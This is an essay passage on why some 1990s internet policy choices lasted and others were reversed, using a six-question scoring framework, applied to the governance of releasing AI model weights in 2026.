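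Privacy groups won an important exception to CALEA. A phone company has to decrypt a customer's messages only if it provided the encryption and has the key. The law therefore guarantees investigators access to the network, but they may not be able to read everything sent over it.

The FBI wanted much the same thing from CALEA as from Clipper, but CALEA probably fared better in large part because phone companies and their customers could not refuse it. Manufacturers did not have to make Clipper phones, and customers did not have to buy them. CALEA applied to every phone company, so customers could not avoid it by switching companies, and no company lost business to a rival without wiretap equipment. Phone companies also served mostly domestic customers and already needed the government's permission to operate. Congress further reduced their objections by authorizing $500 million to help pay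 for changes to older equipment.

CALEA came to cover more services as people moved from telephones to the internet. One clause covers services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that covering them is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to extend CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, and it needed no new vote in Congress.

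Drift has had the opposite effect, because more and more people use messaging apps that encrypt messages from one user's phone to another's. A broadband company that carries those messages can hand over only scrambled data.

The security risk of built-in access became much clearer in September 2024, when reports revealed that the hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American communications companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the group to China and counts at least eight American victims. eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings* reports that, according to federal investigators, the hackers in some cases got into the wiretap systems themselves. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) adds that they accessed lawful requests for wiretaps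 and data, which could show a foreign government whom American investigators were watching.

The FCC found that the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so they would probably have entered these networks even without CALEA. But a system designed to let someone listen without the customer noticing is especially useful to a spy who gets into it.

Regulators responded by arguing about how to protect the access rather than whether to keep it. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. In November the commission, now with a Republican majority, withdrew that ruling by two votes to one. The majority said the earlier FCC had misread the law and that companies had already agreed to improve their security. Companies may build their own wiretap systems, buy them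 from equipment makers, or have a third party judge whether they comply (Nextgov, *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden*, 2025).

By then, the duty to provide access had been in force for more than 30 years, while the ruling on how to secure it had lasted ten months. Police rely on the access, and companies have paid for the equipment. Repealing the duty would require an act of Congress, and repeal alone would not remove the equipment.

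### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on later visits. Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, developed cookies in 1994 so that an online shop could keep track of what was in a customer's basket. But a web page can also contain images and advertisements from other companies' servers, and these servers could set their own cookies, called third-party cookies. An advertising company with banners on thousands of sites could therefore recognize the same browser on all of them and record what its owner read.

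Engineers saw the problem early. In February 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a standard for cookies by Montulli and David Kristol of Bell Labs. It required browsers to block most third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, continued to allow these cookies by default. The IETF can't compel anyone to follow its standards, and in 2011 a new version let browser makers decide whether to block third-party cookies.

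Blocking third-party cookies would have helped users, but few of them knew about the cookies, and almost none paid for their browser. The costs would have fallen on advertising networks and the websites that sold them space, so a browser maker that blocked the cookies would have upset these companies and gained little in return. The online advertising industry was then only a few years old and could have adapted fairly cheaply. Over the next two decades, much of it came to depend on tracking.

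Apple had less to lose because it makes most of its money from devices. Its Safari browser restricted third-party cookies from its release in 2003 and blocked them completely from March 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking known trackers by default in 2019. But Google's Chrome has about two-thirds of the browser market, and Google makes most of its money from advertising.

In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change three times. In July 2024 it dropped the plan and said it would ask users to choose instead, but in April 2025 it decided not to introduce a new prompt for that choice. In October 2025 it retired most of the technologies it had developed to replace the cookies. At the start of 2026, Chrome still allowed third-party cookies by default in its ordinary browsing mode.

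Estimates of how much revenue websites would lose without cookies vary widely. When Google disabled cookies for some users in a 2019 experiment, the average revenue of 500 large publishers from those users fell by 52%. In the same year, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied advertising sales at a large American media company and found that a user's cookie raised revenue by only about 4%, after accounting for other differences between users.

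Google's figure probably overstates how much revenue publishers would lose if all users lost cookies. In its experiment, advertisers could move their money to users who still had them, but after a complete ban they would have to spend it on users without cookies or not at all. The 4% figure comes from a single company, though, and smaller sites may depend more on tracking. Either way, publishers had reason to worry, and it was hard to reassure them without making the change.

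Google's rivals also complained that removing third-party cookies would give Google an advantage. It could still target advertisements using what it knows about people who use its search engine, YouTube and email, while smaller advertising companies could not. In 2022 Google promised Britain's competition regulator that it would not remove the cookies until the regulator's concerns had been resolved. The regulator could therefore block a change that many privacy advocates wanted.

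Since a 2009 amendment, EU rules have generally required websites to get consent before storing cookies that aren't needed to provide their service. Most websites responded by adding a consent banner. This left browser defaults unchanged, and users had to refuse cookies on each new site.

### Why the internet still uses its old addresses

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address so that data can reach it. IPv4, the version that came into general use in the early 1980s, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. That seemed generous at the time. Malcic (2016), in *The problem of future users*, quotes a 1982 document by the engineer David Clark, who counted at most 25 active networks and a few hundred computers. Clark wanted designers to plan for a much larger internet, and gave an upper limit of about 1,000 networks, or perhaps 25,000 computers.

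By the early 1990s engineers expected the internet to run out of addresses. In December 1995 the IETF published the specification for IPv6, which uses 128-bit addresses. That allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses, so nobody should need to ration them again.

A device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A company that adopted IPv6 in 1999 still needed IPv4 to reach nearly everyone else, so it had to pay for both systems and got little benefit from IPv6 until others adopted it too.

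The internet had made a similar change in January 1983, when the early network switched to the set of protocols that includes IPv4. The Defense Department funded that network and could order the operators of its few hundred computers to switch by a set date. By 1995 the internet had millions of computers in many countries, and nobody had the authority to order all their operators to switch.

Address sharing made the change less urgent. Network address translation, which engineers described in 1994, lets a home router use one public address for all the devices in the house. Each connection also carries a port number, and the router keeps a table of which port belongs to which device so that it can forward replies to the right one.

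Internet providers later began to share one address among many households in the same way. An address has about 65,000 ports, so a provider that reserved 1,000 for each household could fit about 65 households on one address. If addresses cost $30 each, a provider with a million households would need about $460,000 worth instead of $30 million worth. It would also have to buy and run the sharing equipment, and some games and file-sharing programs work less well on a shared address. But a provider could do this alone, whereas the benefits of IPv6 depended on others adopting it too.

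The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and a market in used ones developed. That year Microsoft agreed to pay $7.5 million, or $11.25 per address, for 666,624 addresses from Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian manufacturer. Prices rose above $50 in 2021 but had fallen well below that by 2025, which suggests the shortage was no longer getting worse. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service began charging customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address, so at least some companies now save money by using fewer.

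In late 2025, thirty years after IPv6 was first specified, 45% to 50% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, depending on the day. The share was above two-thirds in France, Germany and India, but under a fifth in Spain. Much of India's high share comes from Jio, a mobile company that launched in 2016 and signed up hundreds of millions of customers. A new company that needs so many addresses has more reason to use IPv6 than an old one that received plenty of IPv4 addresses for almost nothing.

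Most of these users can still reach IPv4 sites as well. In Page's terms, using one kind of address does not crowd out the other, so IPv6 could grow slowly without replacing IPv4. Website operators can also ignore IPv6, since nearly every visitor can still reach their sites over IPv4. IPv4 will probably remain in use for many years after most traffic has moved to IPv6, because the owners of the last IPv4 websites and devices will have little reason to change.

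### The public directory of domain owners

The internet's early managers also needed to know whom to call when something broke. Malcic describes a handwritten directory from June 1973 by Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the network's information center in California, listing a contact person and telephone number for each site. In 1982 the same center published the specification for WHOIS, a service that let anyone on the network look up these details. Most users then were researchers at known institutions, so the details were about as sensitive as those in a staff directory.

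The practice of publishing domain owners' contact details continued after the public began using the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit founded in 1998 to manage domain names such as example.com, signed contracts requiring registrars, the companies that sell the names, to publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Someone who registered a domain for a personal blog could expose their home address to advertisers, stalkers and anyone else who looked.

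Privacy regulators in Europe objected to the public WHOIS directory from the early 2000s, but police, trademark owners and security researchers used it to find people behind fraudulent or infringing sites. ICANN makes policy largely by agreement among groups with different interests, and its committees discussed WHOIS for well over a decade without closing it to the public. Registrars had little reason to push for a change, because publication cost them almost nothing and many sold a service that replaced the owner's details with those of another company.

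The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed registrars' incentives. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A registrar that published personal details without a good legal reason could now face a ruinous fine, while hiding them cost little. On 17 May, eight days before the GDPR took effect, ICANN adopted a temporary rule that let registrars remove most personal details from the public directory.

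ICANN still wanted registrars to collect the same information, even if they did not publish it. It sued EPAG, a German registrar that planned to stop collecting separate technical and administrative contacts, on the day the GDPR took effect. Within a week a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to continue, because ICANN had not shown that it needed the extra contacts and a private contract could not override the new law.

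Many registrars also hid the details of customers outside Europe, because treating everyone alike was easier than working out who was covered. In 2021 the consulting firm Interisle estimated that the public directory did not identify the owners of 86.5% of domains, up from about 24% before ICANN's temporary rule. The directory had already lost some of its value before the rule, as owners paid for privacy services. Interisle also thought that registrars were hiding far more than the GDPR required.

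The contracts and software that made domain owners' contact details public lasted two decades because the people who objected to publication could not stop it. The GDPR made publication a legal risk for registrars, who could stop it with a fairly simple change to their systems. The designers of any public registry of AI agents will also have to consider privacy law, which may determine what the registry can show.

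ICANN's permanent policy, in force since August 2025, keeps most of domain owners' personal details out of public view. Investigators can ask a registrar for them, and ICANN has run a central system for such requests since November 2023, but registrars may refuse, and not all of them take part in the system. A 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity restored some access by requiring domain companies to answer justified requests within 72 hours, but it did not reopen the directory to everyone.

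## What separated the choices that lasted from those that were reversed

By 2026 six of the twelve internet choices were still in force and six had ended.

| Choice | Year | State in 2026 | Years until reversal | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 addresses, despite a successor | 1995 | Kept alongside IPv6 | – | – |
| Wiretap access in phone networks | 1994 | Kept | – | – |
| Third-party cookies on by default | 1997 | Kept in Chrome, the most used browser | – | – |
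| Section 230's shield for online services | 1996 | Kept, but courts have narrowed it | – | – |
| 13 as the usual sign-up age | 1998 | Kept in the United States | – | – |
| Ban on taxing internet access | 1998 | Kept, permanent since 2016 | – | – |
| Ban on indecent material | 1996 | Reversed | 1 | Supreme Court |
| Key escrow (the Clipper chip) | 1993 | Reversed | 5 | Lack of buyers, then the White House |
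| Physical-presence rule for sales tax | 1992 | Reversed | 26 | Supreme Court |
| Export limits on strong encryption | about 1980 | Reversed with residue | about 20 | White House, under pressure from industry |
| Public directory of domain owners | about 1998 | Reversed with residue | about 20 | EU privacy law |
| No customs duties on downloads | 1998 | Reversed with residue | 28 | WTO members could not agree on renewal |

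Some of these practices began before the 1990s. The export limits, for example, lasted about two decades after 1979, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024).

A residue is something people built under the old rule and kept using after it ended. Many web servers went on accepting export-grade ciphers, registrars still collect domain owners' details, and some WTO members have promised each other not to tax downloads. A residue can cause trouble long after the argument about the rule is over. Vermeer links export-grade encryption to flaws researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard for public safety agencies, more than 20 years after most of the export limits ended.

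### Six questions

The twelve cases suggest six questions about how hard an early choice will be to reverse. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 2, and a higher score means reversal is harder.

1. Recall: can the thing be recalled? 0 if there is nothing to take back, 1 if people can remove it piece by piece, 2 if nobody can.
2. Coordination: how many parties must move together? 0 if one decision moves everyone, 1 for a limited group, 2 for a crowd that nobody commands.
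3. Reliance: how much investment relies on it? 0 for little, 1 for some, 2 for a great deal.
4. Control: who can change it alone? 0 if one court, official or government can end it, 1 if that takes a legislature or several companies, 2 if it takes agreement among many separate groups.
5. Opposition: is there an organized party that suffers from it? 0 for a strong one, 1 for a weak or divided one, 2 for none.
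6. Expiry: does it end unless renewed? 0 if it does, 1 if someone must review it by a set date, 2 if it simply continues.

The scores below are judgments made with hindsight. They describe each choice as it stood around 2000, or just before it ended if that came sooner.

| Choice | Recall | Coordination | Reliance | Control | Opposition | Expiry | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
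| IPv4 addresses | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Kept |
| Domain directory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Residue |
| Wiretap access | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Kept |
| Third-party cookies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Kept |
| Section 230 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Kept |
| Sign-up age of 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Kept |
| Physical-presence rule | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Reversed |
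| Access-tax ban | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Kept |
| Export limits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Residue |
| Indecency ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Reversed |
| Key escrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Reversed |
| No duties on downloads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Residue |

The rule that a choice will last if its total is 5 or more is right for ten of the twelve. It is wrong about the domain directory, which looked secure until a legislature outside the domain name system threatened registrars with fines. It is also wrong about the access-tax ban, which Congress kept extending even though its end date had made it look fragile.

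The control score best separates the choices that lasted from those that ended. All six that lasted score at least 1, and five of the six that ended score 0. The opposition score does nearly as well, with two exceptions. Four choices score 0 on both, which means that a well-organized opponent had to persuade only one court or one administration, and all four ended.

How much people relied on a choice predicts whether it lasted less well than the theory of increasing returns would suggest. Sellers had built a large business on the physical-presence rule, and five justices ended it anyway. The age limit of 13 lasted, though hardly anyone had invested in it by 2000. Coordination is relevant to only four cases, three of which lasted. Two choices had end dates, and whether they survived depended on who had to agree to the renewal; one did.

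Recall doesn't separate the choices that lasted from those that ended, but it helps predict which of the ended choices left a residue. Two of the three that left one score 1 on recall, and all three that ended cleanly score 0.

These factors do not predict when a choice will be reversed. The indecency ban and the physical-presence rule both had strong opponents and a court that could end them, yet the ban lasted one year and the rule lasted 26. AI changes so quickly that reversing a policy after 26 years may be little better than never reversing it.

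### How far to trust the scores

Hindsight is probably a bigger problem here than luck. Anyone scoring these cases today knows how they ended, and can score a doubtful 1 as a 0 without noticing. Tossing a coin to sort the cases would get at least 11 of the 12 right only about once in 315 attempts, so the control question's record would be surprising even as the best of six questions.

Some of this was hard to see at the time. The law professor Eric Goldman, in Techdirt's *Reflections On Section 230’s Past, Present, And Future On Its 30th Anniversary* (2026), recalls no celebration of Section 230 in 1996, because internet executives feared going to jail under the indecency ban. Roger Cochetti ran internet policy for IBM from 1994, when the internet had about 25 million users and 3,000 websites. In The Hill's *I helped write the rules for the internet in the 1990s*, he writes that most of the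 Americans involved expected many small sites and that few, if any, foresaw the internet giants. Those companies now account for much of the reliance on the 1990s rules and attract much of the opposition to those rules.

Control was easier to judge in advance. A lawyer in 1996 could have explained that it takes Congress to change a statute but not an export regulation, though not how much business would come to depend on Section 230. That is a good reason to give control more weight than the other questions when judging a new rule.

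The sample is also poor, because it consists of twelve hand-picked choices from one sector, most of them American. Rules that survived or caused a famous fight are easier to remember than others. Half of these choices ended within about 30 years, whereas most of the narrowly passed state policies in Freitas-Groff's study were still in force after a century. The list may therefore contain too many contested rules, although faster technological change could also explain part of the gap. Freitas-Groff attributed persistence mostly to inattention, which none of the six questions measures and a list of well-known disputes can hardly test.

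The six questions also leave out whether a rule has organized defenders. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which is not on the list, shows this gap. Congress passed it in 1998, and it protects online services from some copyright claims if they remove infringing material after a complaint. Its score around 2000 would be about 4 (reliance 1, control 1, opposition 0 because record companies are well organized, expiry 2, and 0 for the rest). That score predicts reversal, but the law is still in force, and the online services it protects are also well organized.

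The answers also change over time. Scored again for 2026, Section 230 would get a 2 for reliance, up from before, and its opposition score would fall to 0. Its total would be 5, close to the range where choices ended. Goldman thinks a repeal bill would pass either chamber by an overwhelming margin if it came to a vote, because no politically powerful group still defends the law in public. He counts the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as Congress's second cut to the law. That act requires platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint. In November 2026 senators were trying to use the annual defense bill to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Yet courts still apply Section 230. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit used it to block a design claim against the dating app Grindr, according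 to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

### What the 1990s are supposed to teach

People who cite the 1990s in debates about AI mostly care whether a rule was good, which is a separate question from whether it lasted. In the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, Adam Thierer credits America's digital success to the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which called for minimal government involvement. He notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, blames Europe's heavier rules for its weaker record, and wants AI developers to have the same freedom that internet companies had.

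The comparison with Europe is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of light rules from that of America's other advantages, such as its large single market. American policy also wasn't uniformly light. Congress passed the wiretapping law and the children's privacy law in the same decade, and the government restricted encryption exports until 2000.

The technology industry's own estimate of the effect of banning state taxes on internet access is modest. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) was published by CCIA, a trade association that wants a similar pause on state AI laws. It estimates that if state taxes had raised the price of internet access by 2.5%, the country would have had about 1.2% fewer fixed broadband connections and 1.7% fewer mobile ones in 2014. CCIA puts the resulting loss of output at $48 billion and calls its estimate conservative because many states would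 have charged more. Even so, these figures imply that more than 98% of the connections would have existed without the ban.

Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* (2026) traces the internet's openness to earlier government decisions. A 1956 antitrust settlement opened AT&T's patents to others, IBM began selling software separately from hardware in 1969, and equal access rules let researchers build their network on top of the telephone system. Brookings therefore argues that citing the early internet as a success for light regulation "confuses outcome with origin". Thierer could accept most of this history, since he focuses on the services that companies built on the network rather than the network itself. The disagreement is sharper for AI, where the same few companies often supply both the services and the underlying infrastructure.

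Deliberate policy did not always work. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler writes that Congress designed the 1996 telecommunications law to create competition. Thirty years later, he writes, "scale won", despite more than 100 actions the FCC took to carry out the law.

In CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation, describes the original sin as Section 230 together with John Perry Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, published the same day, which said governments had no authority online. Kurbalija thinks the two led a generation to treat technology companies as exempt from ordinary law. He argues that Section 230 protected an infant industry and stayed in place after the industry matured. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, rejected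 that account in 2020, saying they had acted because no website could monitor everything its users posted. Kurbalija also assumes that the law shields AI companies from liability for what their models write, but courts have not settled whether it does.

Sources also disagree about whether policymakers could have foreseen the internet's security flaws early enough to fix them. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its flaws became locked in after policymakers missed an early chance to fix them. The report's main example is the Morris worm, a 1988 program that infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) replies that no such chance existed. The warning cited in the California report dates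 from 1976, before the internet's protocols were settled, and it identified operating systems as the problem. The review adds that nobody can usefully plan for a new technology more than three or four years ahead.

The Internet Governance Project has the stronger historical argument. But its point about forecasting is also a reason to ask early how a choice could be undone, because a legislature can find out who would have to agree to a repeal without knowing what harm might prompt one.

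### Where the internet is a poor guide to AI

Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found one key difference between AI and the internet: people have worried from the start about AI's risks to human safety and national security, while the internet began without any obvious risk of that kind. He therefore thinks internet-style governance, with most decisions left to private groups, suits AI only if the risks turn out to be minimal.

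Governments may also have less control over AI than they had over the internet. IGCC, a University of California research institute, points out that the internet's basic protocols came from publicly funded work, which left governments with workable ways to influence it after businesses moved in. Private companies design the leading AI models, so a government that wants to change how the models work has to start from outside those companies.

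Other industries offer better precedents for some AI rules. In CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Michael Frank recommends aviation as a model for reporting accidents. Airlines and manufacturers send reports to Mitre, a research organization, which circulates them without names, so companies have less to fear from admitting a problem. A federal program for sharing information about cyberattacks attracted many companies, but few shared anything useful.

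In the 1970s, genetic engineering researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they chose to resume the work under agreed restrictions. None of the twelve internet cases includes such a pause. Vermeer attributes the pause's success to a small research community that agreed on the risks. He doubts that a pause on AI would work without similar agreement, and notes that many who signed a 2023 letter calling for one ignored it themselves.

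The most serious limitation is that none of the twelve choices scores 2 for recall. Each left something that people could at least remove piece by piece, so the list contains no example of a rule that permits irreversible acts. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Governments could not make leaked weapons designs secret again, but they could still control fissile material, watch for tests and restrict missiles. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. Vermeer warns that similar controls may not work for AI if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

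## Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is an act that nobody can undo, and none of the twelve internet choices involved one. Two events in the summer of 2026 show how publication differs from running a model as a service. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). By early July the department had withdrawn the order, as reported in a Shenzhen trade bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026)). On 27 July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which no government order could now switch off in the same way.

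Each release of a model's weights is irreversible, but the norm of releasing weights can change. "Open weights" can mean either the released files or the policy of allowing their release, so it is easy to confuse facts about the two.

### What happens after a release

The developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, and other people copy them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running a model of that size takes far more expensive hardware, but anyone can store a copy until they are able to run it.

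Other people then build on the model. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) gives two examples. BOE, a display panel maker, combined Chinese open models with its own factory data to build a system for its production lines, and developers in Singapore used Alibaba's Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages. Each derivative is a new file that keeps working whatever happens to the original. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

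Companies with enough computing power also host open models and sell access to them. Their customers don't need to handle the weights, and the original developer can't see what those customers ask or cut them off.

A developer who finds a problem in released weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts this with open-source software, which generally becomes more secure when outsiders review it. Users of ordinary software usually want a security fix because the flaw threatens them, but someone who can use a model to attack other people has a reason to keep the uncorrected version.

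After a model's release, governments could still restrict the hardware needed to run it or order hosting companies to drop it. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Such measures would probably reduce casual use a great deal, but they would do less to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group that already had the file.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

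Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Their models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). When Moonshot published K3, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, the delivery company Meituan released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips (China Economic Review, *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips*, 2026). American companies publish weights too. The startup Thinking Machines, for example, released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July (Tunguz, 2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed.

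The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an index of many benchmarks compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The gap is wider for hacking skills, at six to seven months in October (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months in an analysis covered by Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

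The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, the private tests better show how a model handles new tasks.

The Collingridge dilemma is less severe if open models lag behind closed ones, even by half a year. A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. Governments therefore get some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, though half a year is a short time to pass a law.

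Some developers have already changed what they publish. For years Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a newer Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and considers what would happen to national AI projects if Meta became more closed. In July Meta nevertheless joined Nvidia and Palantir in signing an industry letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026).

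Alibaba said in July that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. That month, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba and other companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The Chinese government may therefore have a say in what Alibaba publishes.

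Moonshot made a smaller change by launching K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, as an online service in October and promising the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. Moonshot also cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). It could not do the same for copies of K3 that people had downloaded since July.

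### What governments allow

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, let developers decide whether to publish weights and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open models. The federal vetting plan of 2026 exempts them.

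Support in Washington is not unanimous. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, cites a report that some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models after K3 appeared. There were also rumors that the government would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones. Zhou found in mid-October that it had not. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed the industry letter urging the government to avoid premature limits on open-weight models (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

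A general licensing rule might not survive in court. Judges in the 1990s treated encryption source code as speech, but it is unclear whether model weights count as speech too, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

An abandoned American rule shows how earlier releases can limit later policy. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains, any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model. The second exemption makes sense, because there is little point in restricting a capability that anyone can download. But it also means that a single company in any country could have freed more closed models from control by releasing a stronger open model. The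 Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, provided the weights are public and the license lets anyone use, change and share them. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and keep track of serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Tracking incidents is difficult when other people are running the model.

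China has gone furthest toward creating a point of control over model weights. In July President Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in one speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of large models above a performance threshold that the draft leaves undefined. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, cites a Bloomberg report that the threshold would be 2 trillion parameters, which K3 would meet, or a place among the world's ten best models.

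China's draft export controls would ban some exports, including core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) and tools that generate malicious code (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and anything already public, such as K3, would be exempt.

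Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal, and the consultation closed on 15 November. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration hardly restricts anyone yet, but once companies have to apply before each release, officials can start refusing applications without building a new system. The commerce ministry says the export catalog has been revised routinely since 2001 (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026), so the ministry could also tighten or loosen the terms fairly easily.

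### When waiting is worth the delay

Nobody can undo a release, so it can be worth waiting to learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling harm worth 100 units, and six months of testing would catch 80% of such cases. Releasing it now brings an expected harm of 5 units. Testing it first, and withholding it if it fails, avoids 80% of that harm, or 4 units. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the model's benefits by less than 4 units.

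The harm avoided is the chance of harm, times its size, times the share of dangerous cases that testing catches. The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Case | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Share caught | Harm avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 100 | 80% | 4 |
| Safer model | 1% | 100 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Weak tests | 5% | 100 | 20% | 1 |
| Rare catastrophe | 0.1% | 10,000 | 80% | 8 |

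If delay causes a loss of 2 units, the developer should release immediately when the model is the safer one or the tests are weak, and wait in the other two cases. With the harm and tests from the starting example, waiting is worth that loss whenever the chance of harm is above 2.5%.

Waiting is valuable mostly because releasing weights can't be undone. Suppose the 100 units of harm would be spread evenly over five years. A company that only hosts its model could launch it now, test it for six months while people use it, and switch it off if it fails. Only a tenth of the harm would occur by then, so waiting would save 0.4 units instead of 4. Offering the service first and publishing the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, gives users most of the benefit while the developer can still change its mind. Moonshot left less than two weeks between the two steps, which is long enough to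 find some problems but probably not subtle ones.

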